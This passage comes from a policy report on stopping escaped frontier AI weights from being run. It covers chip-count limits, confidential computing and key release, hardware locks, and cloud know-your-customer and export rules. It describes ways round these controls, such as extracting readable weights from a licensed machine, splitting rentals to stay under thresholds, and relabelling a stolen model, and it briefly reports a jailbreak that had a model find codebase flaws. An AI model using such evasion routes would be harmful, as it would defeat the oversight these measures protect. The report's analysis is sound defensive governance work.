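Huawei's chips are also better at inference than one would expect from these numbers. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has about half the H100's computing speed, but it has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and can read it slightly faster. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's software is less mature, so real performance will probably be lower. Still, having to use these chips would hinder a state much less in running a stolen model than in training its own.

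The draft agreement's rules would not cover a small cluster of a sister chip, the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks this chip uses a cheaper type of memory, similar to that in phones and laptops, because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Thirteen 950PRs have 1,664 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the full-quality K3, yet they count as fewer than seven H100-equivalents. MIRI's extra limit covers only high-bandwidth memory, so a small group could own this cluster without registering it. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Regulators could close the gap by counting any memory attached directly to an AI chip.

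ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI chips, at least by rated computing speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. No export control could now keep the Chinese state from running a stolen model, so a pause would need China's cooperation.

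### Moonshot's shortage

Despite all these chips, Chinese developers don't have enough. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days after launching K3 in July 2026. The company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were approaching its capacity limit (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) presents the episode as a sign of China's wider chip problems.

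Moonshot had everything a thief could steal, as well as the engineers who built the model, and it still couldn't serve everyone who was willing to pay. By late July it was also seeking more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which would be much larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In November it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). American law did not restrict such rentals until a rule took effect later that month.

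This is the best evidence that scarcity limits what a holder of good weights can do, but it has weaknesses. Moonshot may have underestimated demand, as any company can with a new product. Chips are also scarce everywhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can buy, so American controls explain only part of Moonshot's shortage. And while scarcity may have delayed Moonshot's work on improving its model, it did not prevent it, since the company released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3.

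K3's later history is less encouraging for containing escaped weights. The chip shortage limited Moonshot's own service, but it stopped limiting the model once other companies could download the weights and run them on their own chips. A thief who keeps the weights secret faces the same kind of shortage as Moonshot. If he publishes them, their use depends on the total number of chips available to everyone who downloads them.

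Some Chinese companies may also be able to do without Nvidia chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a state with 50,000 domestic chips could develop a stolen model further as well as run it.

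Moonshot also ran short of chips while serving a mass market, so its experience is not evidence that scarcity would stop someone with the weights who needed only 1,000.

### The cost to lawful users

Registration would be a small burden for most lawful users, because a few large companies already own so much of the world's computing. It would be a greater burden for owners of small clusters. A single server with eight B200s counts as 18 H100-equivalents and has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a university lab that bought one would be over the threshold. The draft would let the lab keep its chips, but it might have to house them in a declared data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues point out that people who rent cloud computers already work this way. Owners would also have to accept that inspectors might look at their work, which is a serious matter for a hospital or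 a company with trade secrets.

Limits on total inference would burden lawful users far more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If governments responded to a leak by halving the computing power in lawful use, users would lose about ten million H100-equivalents, even on the old total of 20 million. Prices would rise and available chips would be hard to find, which would hurt a company that planned to run the stolen model on monitored chips but would not affect a small group that already owned 16 chips.

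Export controls have a different drawback, because they mostly move chips from one country to another. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for other buyers, if manufacturers cannot make more of the memory that both chips use. Controls therefore reduce the supply available to a Chinese holder of the weights, but slightly increase it for a thief in Europe or America.

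### How long a limit would hold

Governments could control the future supply of chips fairly well. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The draft agreement would put inspectors in the chip factories and let the United States and China limit the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues also considered stopping production, but thought harmless uses of new chips were worth keeping.

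Existing chips are harder to control. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, which is about right for training leading models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. But companies stop training these models on old chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, long before most of the old ones break. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, although how long they last is disputed. The V100s in Puri's study of fraud came out in 2017, and people still buy them second-hand. A thief who has chips when a pause begins could therefore use them for many years, and could buy more as data centres sell their old ones, unless inspectors enforced the rule on certified destruction.

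New chips also lower the price of a given amount of computing. Performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. If this continued, a cluster equal to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost $125,000 in 2030. The draft's ban on research into better chips would slow the trend, but factories could presumably keep making existing designs.

A hardware limit meant to prevent training weakens quickly as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that the threshold would have to fall threefold each year to keep up, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. A limit on running one particular stolen model would last longer, because the model doesn't get smaller on its own.

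A cap on inference hardware would weaken over time if regulators wrote it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, counting memory and connections as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If that pace continued, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would allow more than five times as much inference after three years. A cap on the size and speed of a cluster's memory would hold up better, because those usually determine how fast a holder can run a stolen model.

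## Engineering evidence: weights encrypted to run only on licensed chips

Limits on hardware do little against someone who needs only a few chips. Encryption could stop even that person, because encrypted weights are useless without the key, no matter how many chips someone has. The developer would give the key only to licensed chips, which are those approved by the developer or an authority.

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent across a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The readable weights then sit in the computer's working memory, where the operating system and the cloud provider's administrative tools can access them, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Chip makers have therefore built trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that keep code and data hidden even from the machine's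 owner. They sell the technique as confidential computing.

### How a chip gets the key

Nvidia publishes a reference architecture, a detailed plan for other companies to copy, for running closed models on customers' own machines. It last updated the plan in June 2026. Nvidia's *Introduction* describes the conflict that the plan is meant to settle: AI labs don't want to hand over their weights, and many customers don't want to send confidential data to a lab. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out roughly these steps:

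1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares the software that will run them, including the operating system. It gives a key server the decryption key and the conditions for releasing it.
2. The customer starts this software in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the rest of the real one can't look into.
3. A checking service sends the machine a new random number. The processor and the AI chip answer with signed reports on their hardware and the software they have loaded. Each report includes the random number, so a recording of an old answer won't work.
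4. The checking service compares the reports with the values it expects. It rejects the machine if, for example, the firmware is the wrong version or somebody has switched off a security feature.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering users.

The signed reports are the attestation. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an ordinary computer can't forge them because Nvidia burns a secret signing key into each chip at the factory, and no software can read that key.

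The developer can withdraw a customer's access by disabling the key. The next time the machine starts, it fails to decrypt the model (Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists this among the tests an installation should pass). But attestation typically happens only once, at startup, so a machine that is already running may keep running the model until somebody restarts it. A developer who wanted licences to expire on time would have to write software that requests a new licence every few hours or days.

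The lock controls where a model runs and has little effect on what people do with it. In Nvidia's plan, the developer doesn't see the customer's questions or the model's answers. A criminal with a licensed machine would therefore escape the monitoring that ordinary AI services carry out, unless the developer had built filters into the software.

### Which copy the thief gets

A small group that copies the encrypted weights from a customer's disk can't generate any output with them. This blocks even expert advice to an attacker, which no limit on chips could prevent. But if the group gets a readable copy, the protection has no effect, because the group can run the weights on its H100s or Mac Studios without contacting the key server.

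Developers' own systems are the most likely place to find readable copies of the weights, because training produces so many. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials, notes that work on confidential computing has concentrated on inference, although training systems hold equally sensitive material. A spy inside a lab would presumably look for the weights on training systems and ignore customers' encrypted copies.

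A pause might make it easier to eliminate readable copies of the weights. A developer has less use for them once training stops, so it could encrypt the finished model and delete everything else. But safety researchers would still want to examine the weights, and rival states couldn't verify the deletion.

The alternative is to lock the chips so that they can't run a model, or can't run at all, without permission. This could work even after an unencrypted copy of the weights had escaped, but only if the thief couldn't get chips without the lock.

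| What the holder has | Effect of locking the weights | Effect of locking the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy, no licensed machine | Stops all use | Adds nothing |
| Encrypted copy and a licensed machine | Allows use until the licence ends or the holder breaks the protection | Could also limit the amount of use |
| Readable copy and ordinary chips | None | None |
| Readable copy and only locked chips | None | Could stop or limit use |

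A company that buys the weights from a thief could be in any of these positions. The state where the developer is based probably already has access to a readable copy, so only locked chips could restrain it.

### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing, the simplest lock on a chip, works the same way whichever model is running. Each chip periodically needs a new licence, which is a short message with a cryptographic signature. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no internet connection, and the owner could bring the licence on a memory stick. An authority could refuse to renew the licences of smuggled chips or of chips whose owner was running a stolen model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button", along with model locking, which would restrict where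 models can run. They concede that some of their measures are not ready, particularly those that need changes to hardware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which a chip without a licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance. If that limit applied to memory as well as arithmetic, the small group's 16 H100s would drop from half a billion tokens a day to about 5 million. A break-in that needs 300 million tokens would then take two months instead of 14 hours. But the 2 million tokens of expert advice in the earlier example would take only about ten hours, and a state's 50,000 chips would still do the work of 500. Stopping unlicensed chips completely would be safer, but it would do more damage if a mistake kept a licence from arriving.

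James Petrie, who works on hardware for AI governance, has designed a switch that stops the chip completely. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has its own usage allowance, which runs down as the chip works and which only a new licence can refill. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against tampering.

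A lock that stops only particular models is harder to build, because it has to recognise them. The obvious method, a list of forbidden cryptographic fingerprints, would stop only unaltered copies, because a fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file and changing a single weight changes it. A small group would have to change nearly all the weights anyway to compress a model of K3's size into its chips' memory.

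A list of permitted models avoids this problem, since an altered model would not be on it. But somebody would have to approve every new version of every lawful model, including a student's experiments. The chip would also have to distinguish AI from other work that uses the same arithmetic, such as weather simulation. Otherwise a thief could disguise the stolen model as that other work.

### Guarantees built around the chip

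*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that could lock both weights and chips. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this secure processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

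The secure processor encrypts a model's weights as they leave the chip, so that only a chosen set of other sealed chips can decrypt them. If the developer trains on sealed chips from the start, a readable copy need never exist outside them. This is the proposal's main advantage over current confidential computing, which developers mostly use for finished models.

The secure processor locks the chip by enforcing rules that the chip's owner can't change. One rule could require a licence for any computation above a certain size, which would catch large-scale use of an altered model without having to identify the model. More ambitious rules might need an AI model to inspect the work, but that AI model might have to run on the chip it was inspecting. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could check the chip's work by recalculating random samples of it.

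The rules can change after the chips are sold. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring an update about every three months, with chips that miss it ceasing to work. Owners could ignore a new rule until the next update was due, so they could keep using a leaked model for up to three months after the leak. A shorter interval would reduce that delay but place a greater burden on everyone who runs chips. Devices that let data in but not out could deliver frequent licences to isolated data centres without exposing their secrets.

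Banks and other users have protected small cryptographic processors with enclosures of this kind for more than 20 years, and some companies sell enclosed processors with the highest American security certification. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it produces so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if an H100's 700 watts had to escape through two centimetres of copper, the chip side would be 42 degrees Celsius hotter than the outside. They think the cooling problem can be solved but are less certain that the best enclosures can withstand an attack by a state.

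In 2024, they reported work on a prototype made from ordinary components for less than $5,000. It wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. They hoped factories could mass-produce a complete design within two to four years.

### What exists in 2026

The closest thing to a demonstration of licensed weights came in November 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the security company Mithril built a system in which one party leases a model to another that it doesn't trust (*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment*, 2023). The borrower runs the model on its own machine, while the lender gets a reliable count of the computing used and can shut the model down. The code is public. The system ran on Intel's ordinary processors, which are slow for large models, and its builders said it needed further protection before anyone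 could rely on it.

Commercial versions now run on AI chips. In October 2025, the data security company Fortanix announced a ready-made system for customers' premises (Fortanix, 2025). It includes attestation and a dedicated hardware device that guards the keys. Fortanix's software also manages the keys in a configuration that Nvidia has tested, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI use the technology to protect model weights in customers' data centres, and that Deepgram uses it for voice models.

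These products are good evidence that attestation and key release work in everyday business, but weaker evidence about escaped weights, because most customers have signed a contract and have little reason to attack their own machines.

Size is another constraint, because Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems can protect a model spread over at most eight chips. The full-quality K3 barely fits on eight B300s and does not fit on eight B200s. If a larger model needed two machines, the developer would also have to secure the traffic between them.

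Gekker and colleagues want to replace this arrangement with a sealed inference module, which they call a secure weight module. In an ordinary protected machine, dozens of components have to be secure, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would hold the weights and do all the calculations in one tamper-resistant device, with no operating system or other general-purpose software. It would accept a question and return an answer. Its main parts would be:

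- a memory for the weights that the maker can write only once
- a separate memory for questions, answers and intermediate results, with fixed connections that can't carry weights out
- an AI chip that can perform only the operations needed for inference
- an independent monitor that raises an alarm if the chip does anything else

Such a device would keep the weights secret and, if it can't do training and its memory can't change, would also prevent the customer from removing the model's safeguards with further training. Inspectors might also find modules easier to count than copies of a file. However, a developer has to train the model before putting it into a module, so a readable copy could escape beforehand.

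The module is several years from production. Gekker and colleagues also warn that even a perfect one would leak something about the model through its answers, because a customer can use them to train another model (distillation). They suggest giving less detailed answers and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Decades of research have shown which requests the small devices that guard cryptographic keys can safely answer, but Gekker and colleagues see no comparable body of work for AI.

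### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" measures have a working version, and "near-term" measures need more engineering work but no basic research. Measures rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" measures are ideas without a clear path to completion. The table lists the ratings that matter most for escaped weights.

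| Measure | Possible use against escaped weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with commercial hardware | Give keys only to approved machines | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands hostile states | Do the same when a state holds the machine | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Lock weights to sealed chips and enforce rules | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside chips | Stop chips without a licence | Requires R&D |
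| Remote disablement | Stop chips that reach the wrong country or owner | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of that work is out of date. Ansari wrote in April 2026, relying on an earlier paper about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet support several chips at once, but Nvidia's newer systems do support it. "Near-term" also seems too cautious for commercial attestation, which companies already sell. Newer products don't much change the ratings for locks on chips, though, because confidential computing wasn't designed to stop owners from running whatever they like.

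Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such locks, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Gekker and colleagues also give 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against states, but their figure probably comes from the same estimate, so it adds little independent support. If work had started in earnest in December 2026, locked chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so they would not be widely available in the first years of a pause that began in 2027.

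### When the holder has the machine

Ansari reports that independent tests have repeatedly found flaws in protected processors already on sale. Nobody should therefore rely on current hardware to keep its secrets from a capable attacker who physically holds it. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack and a dishonest key server administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover. The design is meant to stop people with remote or administrative access, including data centre staff, from reading the weights with their normal tools.

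Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups. A state might defeat the protection on individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing so for thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari would therefore accept protection that attackers could break if the attacks left traces for inspectors to find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for broken seals. A state that interfered with the design or manufacture of a whole series of chips would be a more serious threat.

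This argument is convincing for locks on chips. A state that wanted to use 50,000 locked chips would have to defeat the lock on each one, unless it found a flaw common to all of them. Locks are less effective against a small group, which needs to unlock only 16 chips.

The argument fails for locks on weights, because a holder who extracts the weights from one licensed machine can run them on any number of ordinary chips and can publish them for everyone else. Inspectors might find the damaged machine a month later, but they couldn't recover the weights. Petrie and colleagues recognise this difference and write that a high cost per device is enough against some threats, while against others the hardware should prevent even a single extraction.

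A developer who relies on encrypted weights should therefore still guard the machines. Licensed chips in a few well-guarded data centres protect the weights much better than the same chips in thousands of offices, the market that Nvidia's reference architecture serves. Selling encrypted copies to more customers also gives attackers more machines to choose from. Without guards, encryption would probably stop most small groups and many companies, but a regime couldn't count on it to stop a state that had a licensed machine in its own laboratory.

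### Older chips

Older chips don't undermine weight encryption as long as no readable copy of the weights escapes. They can't produce the required attestation, so the key server doesn't send them the decryption key. Nvidia's V100 generation already checked that nobody had altered the chip's internal software, and later generations added features such as encrypted firmware. Key release also depends on a built-in root of trust and attested startup, which Nvidia first added in the H100's generation, Hopper, along with its protected mode for AI chips.

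Older chips are the main gap in a lock built into the chips, because no existing chip refuses to run an unapproved model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that new firmware could add a weaker version of their guarantees to existing chips, perhaps with a seal that shows whether someone has opened them. A large cloud company might install both if the law required it, but a thief would keep the old firmware.

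Locked chips would therefore have to replace the old ones, which governments would have to collect or destroy. Otherwise, a thief who already had old chips could avoid the lock until they wore out, which could take many years.

### The cost in speed

Protected inference can be almost as fast as ordinary inference. Nvidia, which sells the B300 chip, tested a 397-billion-weight model from Alibaba on B300s, using software its engineers had adapted to the protected mode. Nvidia found that protection reduced output by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the number of users and the length of the text.

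Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a much wider range. They work for Tinfoil, which sells protected inference. With well-adapted software, the time between tokens rose by as little as about 1%. With the standard version of vLLM, it rose by about 30% when the chips were busy with many requests and by more than 100% when there were few, which more than halves the speed at which each user gets an answer. Most of the results come from a single run in each mode, so small differences are unreliable.

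The arithmetic takes no extra time, because the weights are readable inside the chip. The delay arises when the ordinary processor and the AI chip exchange data or commands, which in protected mode they must encrypt and pass through a shared staging area. On a B300, starting one small piece of work took 26 millionths of a second instead of 7.4, and a model may start hundreds or thousands of these for each token. Software can avoid much of the delay by recording the whole sequence once and starting it with a single command.

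Training slows down more. Verma and Drean trained models with 31 billion and 70 billion weights on eight chips and lost 18% to 21% of the normal speed when they adjusted all the weights. They lost about 30% when they trained only a small set of added weights, because each step involved less arithmetic but had the same delays. Losses this large give a company in a race a reason to keep training on unprotected machines, but they would matter much less during a pause.

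The sealed module doesn't exist, so nobody has measured its speed. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a speed loss of less than 10%. For the flexible guarantees, Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power if the chip had to do the work itself. Only lawful users would experience this lost performance, because a thief with a readable copy would run the model at full speed.

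### Who would hold the keys?

In a commercial deal, the developer decides who gets the key, and both sides trust Nvidia to have built the chips honestly. Rival states couldn't easily accept those terms. Nvidia puts the signing keys into its chips and runs the service that checks their reports, so China would have to trust an American company, and the United States would face the same problem with Huawei. Outsiders can't fully check Nvidia's design either. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together from scattered sources how the H100's protected mode works, because the system is proprietary and lacks public specifications. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor controls the keys by default in today's systems, and that sealed modules may need a different arrangement.

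Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design of the secure processor, so that any party could look for hidden functions and check randomly chosen chips against it. They also suggest putting three secure processors from different manufacturers beside each AI chip and acting on the majority's result, so that a dishonest manufacturer would need help from a second one to change the outcome.

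They propose that a chip accept new rules only if enough members of an agreed group have signed the update. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing, but if one signature were enough, either could license its own violation. A larger group with majority voting would avoid both problems, but the two countries with the most chips might not accept being outvoted. Ansari rates a similar idea, joint cryptographic approval of training runs, as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if a member doesn't respond.

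Countries that import chips have more to fear than either of the two, because whoever can withhold licences can stop their hospitals' and banks' computers along with a stolen model. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones and thinks many states would refuse to give anyone that power.

To reassure chip owners, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting them permanently return any chip to one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size, if they find later rules too intrusive. That could be a reasonable compromise for a ban on training, which needs large clusters. But it would work poorly after weights had escaped, because owners could reject a new rule against the stolen model and still run it on a small cluster.

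## Law and practice: know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Locks on chips would take years to spread, and encryption helps only if the developer applied it before the theft. Governments could introduce know-your-customer (KYC) rules much sooner, because cloud companies already keep customer accounts, send bills and have the ability to switch off a customer's machines. The rules would work against someone who has the weights but has to rent chips because they own too few.

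Renting is the cheapest way to run a large model for a short time. Renting 16 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $32 an hour, while buying them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 300-million-token network break-in described earlier would take 14 hours on the 16 rented chips and cost about $450. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at the same rate would cost about $17.5 million.

### What the cloud company would do

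Banks have to identify their customers, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones. Under similar rules, a company that rents out AI chips would check each new customer's identity and, for a business, find out who owns it. It would record how many chips the customer used and for how long, report unusually large or suspicious rentals, and cut the customer off if the authorities ordered it to. Cutting off access is much easier with rented chips than with sold ones, because a cloud company can end a rental within minutes, while a government may never find a chip again after it is sold.

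Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such rules in 2023. They wanted the American government to require them of companies that supply computing power for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024, giving cloud companies four roles, which Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists in a study of controls on inference:

- Securers protect the models and machines in their data centres.
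- Record-keepers store information about who uses computing power and how much.
- Verifiers check that customers are doing what they claim to be doing.
- Enforcers limit or end the access of customers who break the rules.

The early proposals were mainly about training, where a developer who rents thousands of chips for months is easy to notice. Ansari points out that inference reaches providers as large numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, and that nobody has worked out how KYC would work for inference.

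That difficulty is greatest for companies that sell a model's answers, because they would have to check millions of separate requests. Someone with escaped weights instead rents chips and runs the model without the developer's help, so the cloud company sees an account, a number of machines and a bill. Such a rental is easier to check than those requests but harder to spot than a training run, because it may involve only two machines for one night.

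### American rules since 2024

The United States has tried three approaches. The table converts the newest rule's threshold into H100s.

| Rule | Who has to check | What they check | Minimum size | Is inference covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of January 2024 | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identity of foreign customers; large training runs | None for identity | By the identity check only | Apparently never final |
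| Rule of January 2025 | Exporters of chips and of closed models' weights | Destination and parent company | For weights, 10^26 FLOP of training | Only through limits on chips | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 |
| Rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories | Whether customers belong to companies based in China or another listed country | About 760 H100s | Yes | In force |

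The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal came closest to ordinary know-your-customer rules. Its identity check applied to rentals of any size, so it would have covered a foreign thief who rented a single machine, but an American thief would only have had to show that he was American. Cloud providers would have had to report customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but not customers who ran a stolen model. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and the department seems never to have issued a final rule.

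A few days before that, the outgoing Biden administration had published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule changed the controls on advanced chips and added the first control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

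The export control on model weights would have done little about escaped weights, because thieves are unlikely to apply for export licences, though it might have made lawful holders more careful. Its threshold is also outdated. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and according to Anthropic's McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that.

A government can't easily make cloud companies responsible for what runs on their chips while customers use confidential computing, which relies on hardware designed to stop those companies from looking. The chip controls raised this problem, and any stricter KYC rule would too. SemiAnalysis argued that the controls made confidential computing "effectively illegal", because cloud companies would have to know what customers were doing on clusters of 10,000 chips or more to be sure they weren't building frontier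 models. Nobody enforced the rule, so this argument was never tested.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates American competition with China, cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was using about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, more than the state in the earlier examples has.

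The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. Officials decide each application individually. If a data centre takes on these customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

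Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a second set of licences, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The American government sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.

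"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The small group's 16 chips are 2% of the threshold, and the company's 1,000 exceed it by about a third. The measure does not include memory, so a data centre could supply 750 H200s without a licence, even though they have three-quarters more memory than the same number of H100s.

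The rule covers inference. Its text mentions both training and running advanced models, and whether it applies depends on how much computing power the customer gets, regardless of what they use it for. The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Someone would have to check that customers who claim this exception are really running recommender systems.

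Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several if they are linked and share work as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether those sites count as linked, and whether to serve Chinese customers separately. So a Chinese company that wanted 1,000 H100s could apparently rent 500 from each of two unconnected data centres without either data centre needing a licence. Splitting the chips this way would slow a large training run but hardly affect inference.

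An exporter also needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't rely on not asking questions. But a customer that hides its ownership well might still get past an honest supplier. By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short to see how well data centres were complying.

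It is a weak backstop mainly because the government designed it for another purpose, to keep Chinese companies from using American chips. It doesn't apply to a European criminal gang running a stolen model, however many chips the gang rents. It also works through exports and transfers of chips abroad, which seems to leave out data centres in the United States, and it wouldn't normally cover a data centre full of Huawei chips. The House committee had asked Congress for a broader power through the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the bureau restrict cloud access in the same way as exports.

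### Checking the customer leaves out the model

A cloud company could check every customer perfectly and still not know which models they run. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that, under the new rule, American-owned data centres still rent chips to inference providers, companies that run models and sell the answers. Many of these providers offer Chinese models to customers around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, were offering the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

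This is legal, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the providers aren't Chinese. But it shows how widely a model can spread through companies that would pass any identity check. If someone published stolen weights during a pause, a government would have to forbid providers to run that model. Large providers would probably obey, since they have a lot to lose. A small one could offer the model under another name, and the cloud company renting it chips would see only a legitimate business with growing demand.

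### The June 2026 directive

One test of identity checks involved a developer's own customers. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

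The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that the jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

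Anthropic shut out its American customers as well because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A user's email address, payment card and location don't establish nationality. A French engineer living in Boston with an American bank account is still a foreign national. To comply without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have needed to collect and check passports or similar documents before the order arrived.

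The shutdown lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Access began to return on 1 July, and Anthropic no longer had to sort its users by nationality.

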